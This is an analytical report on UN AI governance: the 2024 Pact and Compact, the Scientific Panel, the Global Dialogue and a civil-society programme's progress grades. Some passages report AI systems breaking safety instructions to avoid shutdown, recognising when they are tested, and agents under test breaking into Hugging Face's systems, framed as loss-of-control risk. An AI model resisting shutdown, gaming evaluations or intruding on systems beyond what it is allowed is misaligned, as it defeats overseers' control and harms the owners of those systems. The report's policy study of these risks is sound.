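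Governments agreed only to "continue to assess" the risks and opportunities of other military uses of AI. Civil society speakers in Nairobi had wanted the Pact to reject military uses of AI altogether. Action 25, on nuclear weapons, does not mention AI, although the programme had proposed a ban on nuclear weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

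Guterres had asked his High-level Advisory Body on AI to consider a new agency. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and they served in a personal capacity. They published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, 2024), three days before governments adopted the Pact.

The advisers did not recommend an agency for the time being. They gave two main reasons in their report, which the UN published: nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The advisers also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. They recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the panel, the dialogue and related work.

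They also doubted the comparison with the IAEA because, as Nabil had noted, nuclear energy depends on specific materials and AI does not. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected AI weapons to be neither. This is a stronger objection than governments' reluctance, which could change.

The advisers suggested that governments might reconsider creating an agency if developers looked likely to build AI that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". The agency they outlined would verify that states and companies met their obligations, investigate incidents and coordinate emergency responses. It would be a stronger body than the IA2, which would monitor companies but have no role in emergencies.

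The advisers admitted that a response that begins only when a threat appears may come too late, because AI moves fast and is hard to understand from outside. They hoped that regular scientific assessments would give enough warning. But they did not define their thresholds precisely, and member states would still decide whether to act. A government that opposed an agency could deny that AI had crossed a threshold.

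### Proposals and outcomes compared

| What the programme proposed | What governments adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A UN agency for AI that would monitor companies' safeguards | No agency |
| An expert panel on AI and cyber-technology, modelled on the IPCC | A scientific panel on AI, with its details left to later talks |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Talks towards an "instrument" that might or might not be a treaty |
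| The Compact as a cross-cutting development goal with its own targets and indicators | A separate agreement whose AI commitments carry labels linking them to existing goals |

In the last row, the programme's proposal and the Compact are closer than they look. The programme wanted to connect technology with the existing Sustainable Development Goals, and the Compact lists the goals that each AI commitment is meant to serve. The scientific panel, for example, comes under Goal 17, on partnerships. But the AI commitments have no indicators, so a government can report that it is "promoting" safe AI without having to show any particular result.

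### Did the campaign influence the text?

No known draft, resolution or statement by a diplomat credits the programme with any of the AI provisions, though a full search of the negotiating papers might find one.

The Compact does credit the advisory body, in a passage where governments ask the Secretary-General for funding ideas and tell him to take account of the body's recommendations on a global AI fund. Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, rapporteurs for the body, wrote in the Taipei Times that governments had taken up several of its recommendations, including the scientific panel. They were praising their own work, and the final report came out too late to have much effect on the drafting. But the body had published an interim report in December 2023, and the reference to its fund shows negotiators knew about its ideas.

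Guterres suggested an agency before the programme did. In June 2023 he raised the idea of a UN body similar to the IAEA, and in July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI. The programme's report followed in September.

The programme has a slightly better case on the panel, since it published its proposal a month before a much more famous group did. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) also took the IPCC as its model. Its seven authors included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their panel would assess what AI could do, how fast it was improving and what dangers it posed. It would have no power to regulate, and would protect companies' trade secrets so that they would share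 detailed information.

The UN's panel is broader than that and closer to the programme's version, since it covers opportunities as well as risks and must have a regional balance. However, most UN members are developing countries, which would probably have insisted on both anyway. Governments also dropped some of the programme's more distinctive ideas. They called the panel "independent" where the programme had said "intergovernmental", left cyber-technology out of its title and did not attach it to an agency.

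Bremmer co-wrote the rival proposal and then served on the advisory body's executive committee, a more direct connection to the UN than any known for the programme. That makes him a more likely source of the idea at the UN, but it does not prove that he brought it there.

There is better evidence that the programme affected how civil society took part. In Nairobi, Guterres said that the ImPact Coalitions, a format Yusuf helped to create, "promise a new era of engagement". He was praising the format, not a design for AI governance. The programme gave campaigners something specific to ask for and probably helped to keep AI institutions on the agenda of sympathetic governments. Governments would probably have agreed to a scientific panel without it.

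### Ponzio's own verdict

Ten days after the summit, Ponzio told Correio Sabiá that serious discussion of AI in the Compact was "a first step", but that the Compact was non-binding and its goals aspirational. He still wanted the IA2 and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The programme's 2024 report, published the month of the summit, had also proposed a scientific panel that would go beyond the one the Compact described.

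He worried most that governments would repeat the mistake of 1945, when they set up a Security Council that gave most countries no lasting say. He said bad decisions about AI now could take decades to undo. That risk is a good argument for including more countries from the start, but also for not rushing to set up the IA2.

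## How are the UN's AI panel and dialogue working, and how does the programme judge them?

The Scientific Panel has made a quick start, while the Global Dialogue has produced little so far beyond a general call for cooperation. The panel published a broad report four months after its first meeting, then a shorter paper on a specific incident in September 2026. The dialogue met in Geneva for two days in July, and its first real test will be a round of talks between governments in 2027. Neither body can compel a company or a government to do anything. Ponzio's programme used a weak method to grade the panel's appointment as "minimal progress", though the grade is fair.

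### What governments agreed in 2025

The Compact left the design of both bodies to later talks. Governments settled it in a UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August, so the United States did not vote against it at that stage.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must write a summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add shorter "thematic briefs". The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe what a safeguard achieves but cannot tell governments to adopt it. The panel only reviews existing research, so it depends on what companies and outside scientists choose to publish.

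The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not bar people with conflicts or require the UN to publish the disclosures. The programme's 2023 plan for an expert panel had no disclosure rule.

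The dialogue takes place once a year, for up to two days, alongside an existing UN meeting in Geneva or New York. Ministers speak, the panel presents its report, and governments, companies and civil society discuss set themes. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one, choose the main topics and write a summary.

Governments kept both bodies out of military matters. Neither can take up autonomous weapons, on which the programme wants a treaty.

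### Forty members and two votes against

The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2, as UN Press recorded. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not record a vote.

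The United States had asked for the vote and objected strongly to the panel's creation. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote.

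The objection matters because the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's own report. China has 15 per cent. Despite the objection, two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members of the panel. China also has two members, the maximum for any country.

The panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026. Its elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

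### The panel's first report

The members wrote their preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They released it on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), five days before the Geneva dialogue.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. It cited a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess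 the most capable models.

The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for clear evidence of harm may get it too late to act. The panel said it could not tell whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, or how much it increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. It had collected dozens of policies and codes for governing AI but found little evidence that they work. This first report therefore offers limited help to governments choosing between such policies, though the panel plans a brief on the subject.

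The panel had full discretion over the text, without the government approval that the IPCC requires. Its members broadly agreed with the findings but did not have to endorse every point. This saved a great deal of time, but governments can ignore the findings more easily than if they had approved them.

People who want stronger governance have also criticised the report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to its definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argued that this leaves out the people who design and train them, and that policymakers will repeat the omission. He also pointed out that the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. His criticism of the definition is fair, but the panel also describes at length how a few companies in two countries dominate AI, so few readers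 would conclude that nobody is responsible. The panel could easily correct the definition in its next report.

### Two days in Geneva

The dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres opened it by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities. He hoped that broad participation would lead to concrete action, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

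The reported outcome was much vaguer. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says participants called for inclusive, beneficial and collaborative global governance and wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. Almost any government could accept this, because it does not specify which measures, who would pay for them or what would happen to a company that refused.

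The dialogue's design partly explains the result, since each session leads only to a summary by the co-chairs. The work gets harder with the second session, in New York in May 2027, whose co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will inform the review of the Compact.

That schedule is slow for AI. At the launch of the panel's report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. The Compact review falls in the General Assembly session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. If the trend in the panel's report continued, AI systems would be able to complete software tasks by the start of that session that were at least four times as long as those they could complete in July 2026.

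### From September to December 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy.

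The brief is the best evidence so far that the panel is useful. The panel analysed a new danger within months, much faster than the IPCC does, and gave its findings to governments when their leaders were in one place.

By November, new co-chairs were preparing the 2027 dialogue. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommended that they use the panel's work to guide the consultations. This would help keep the talks specific. Governments could start from a finding, such as the shortage of reliable ways to control AI agents, and discuss what each is prepared to do about it.

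Secretary-General Guterres, who selected the panel's members and spoke for both new institutions, finishes his term on 31 December 2026. His successor will have less than five months to prepare for the New York session. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but governments could decide during the Compact review to change or close either the panel or the dialogue before then.

### Independence, money and power

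Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, discussed the panel's independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argued that governments need scientific advice that takes account of politics, that scientists need freedom from political pressure, and that an institution loses its authority if it fails to balance the two.

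The panel has some protection from outside influence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. But a UN office runs the panel's secretariat, and several of its rapporteurs come from UN agencies with their own AI work, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, so the panel should be especially careful when it assesses UN programmes.

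Funding is a more immediate worry. Governments told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invited donations, which must be public. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and its secretariat acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them. No AI companies are on the list, which is good for the panel's independence, but four donors are a narrow base and the UN has little money to spare. Ponzio and colleagues report in the 2026 GGIR that members owed about $1.57 billion to the UN's regular budget at the end of 2025, and that the 2026 budget cuts some 2,900 posts.

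Neither body has enforcement powers, so the panel cannot demand a company's test results and the dialogue cannot punish a government that breaks a promise. They can influence only those willing to listen, and the American government has made clear that it does not want the UN to govern AI.

There is still a good case for a forum open to every country. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies disagree about the risks of AI, the safeguards it needs and who should set them. Smaller forums can agree faster, but Ponzio has pointed out that they leave most countries out. A government with no AI laboratory can now get a free scientific assessment and question the people who wrote it. That may help a small country more than a treaty that the United States and China refuse to sign.

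### How the Pact Monitoring Toolkit works

The programme launched its toolkit in 2025 with 24 of the Pact's 56 Actions. The 2026 edition covers 40, and the programme plans to cover them all in 2027. Researchers break each Action into smaller commitments and assess them in five steps:

1. They choose an **indicator**, something they can count or measure. Where possible, they borrow one from an existing system such as the Sustainable Development Goals.
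2. They set a **target**, which may be a number or simply "increase".
3. They record a **baseline**, the situation in September 2024, when governments adopted the Pact.
4. They find the **latest data**.
5. They give a **grade**. A move of at least 5 per cent towards the target is "substantive progress", and a smaller move is "minimal progress". No significant change is "no progress", and a reversal of at least 5 per cent is "regression".

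The 2026 report grades 452 indicators: 132 show substantive progress, 120 minimal progress, 136 no progress and 64 regression. Ponzio and colleagues correctly conclude that more than half show some progress. But this count gives a small rise in treaty signatures the same weight as a large fall in humanitarian aid, so it is a weak measure of whether the Pact as a whole is succeeding.

Some of the grades are also wrong or misleading. One indicator for ending hunger is an index of world food prices, with a target of 100. The index rose from 124.6 to 125.3, away from the target, and the researchers graded this as minimal progress. Another indicator counts how often the General Assembly has used its power to hold a debate after a veto in the Security Council. The researchers graded an increase from 17 to 18 as "substantive progress", although the count rose because a country had cast another veto.

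### What the grades show about AI

The panel appears under Action 30, a promise that science and technology will help everyone enjoy their human rights. The full online toolkit tracks eleven items for it, and the 2026 report prints four of them.

| Indicator | Baseline | Latest data | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of UNESCO's AI readiness method | Method created in 2023 | 80 countries | Substantive progress |
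| International bodies working on AI rules | A passage in the Global Digital Compact | 40 people appointed to the Scientific Panel | Minimal progress |
| Access to the internet and 5G | 5.5 billion people online | 6 billion people online | Substantive progress |
| World spending on assistive technology | $21.95 billion in 2022 | $28.2 billion in 2024 | Minimal progress |

UNESCO's method helps a government assess how ready its country is for AI, including its laws, data, skills and ability to regulate. The number of countries using it rose from 60 in 2024 to 80 in 2026, well over the 5 per cent threshold. The assessment is useful preparation, but completing it doesn't guarantee that a government will pass a good law, or any law at all.

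The researchers must have used their judgement to grade the panel, because the 5 per cent rule can't be applied to a passage of text. "Minimal" is a reasonable grade for a new body that had not yet published anything. But they list the panel among "regulatory bodies", although it cannot regulate, and say the Secretary-General appointed it, although the General Assembly did. Their grade for assistive technology also breaks the 5 per cent rule, since spending rose by 28 per cent.

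The four indicators measure activity and access. None of them would get worse if AI became more dangerous or if a government started using it to spy on its critics, so they are poor evidence that AI governance has improved since 2024. Ponzio and colleagues acknowledge that governance commitments are hard to measure and that the data have gaps.

The programme could use better indicators, such as the number of countries that require independent tests of powerful models, developers that report serious incidents, or people who have won compensation after an AI system violated their rights. The panel's planned brief on which policies work could suggest others in time for the 2028 review.

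### What the programme now asks for

Under the flagship commitment that covers the panel and the dialogue, the programme's main requests to governments and the UN are about human rights:

- Governments should require **human rights impact assessments** for technologies such as AI and biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or fingerprints. A developer or user would have to work out whose rights a system might harm.
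- They should build ways of assessing progress into the **review of the Compact**, in partnership with the panel and the dialogue.
- The UN should **engage companies** actively at the dialogue's sessions in Geneva and New York.

The programme also wants national AI rules to include human rights standards, and safeguards for mining the materials that new technologies need. Ponzio and colleagues call the dialogue's Geneva meeting the first session in one place and the second in another. The UN counts Geneva as the first and New York as the second, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

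Impact assessments are the strongest of these requests, because national governments can introduce them without waiting for the UN. Their value depends on details the programme does not give. A company that assesses its own product in private has an incentive to find few problems. Governments would need to decide who carries out the assessment, who can read it and whether a bad result stops the product from going on sale.

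The IA2 is not among the ten flagship commitments or the AI recommendations of the 2026 report. Ponzio and colleagues do not explain there whether they have abandoned the agency or set it aside until governments are more receptive. Leaving it out is politically sensible while the UN is cutting staff and the United States opposes even an advisory panel. But it also leaves the programme without a proposal for checking what AI companies do, which was the most important of the agency's five tasks.

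### The G20 route

Ponzio's work for the G20 gives him another way to reach the American government. T20 U.S., the think-tank group he co-directs, launched its working groups in Washington in April 2026. The programme lists the G20's "Pioneering Innovations in AI and Emerging Technologies" track as an opportunity to advance Action 30 before 2028.

The G20 includes the United States and China, and its members can discuss AI without accepting that the UN should govern it. That makes it a better place than the Global Dialogue to seek an understanding between the two countries with the most computing power. But the name of the G20 track suggests more interest in developing AI than in restraining it, and most of the countries the Global Dialogue was meant to include have no seat of their own in the G20.
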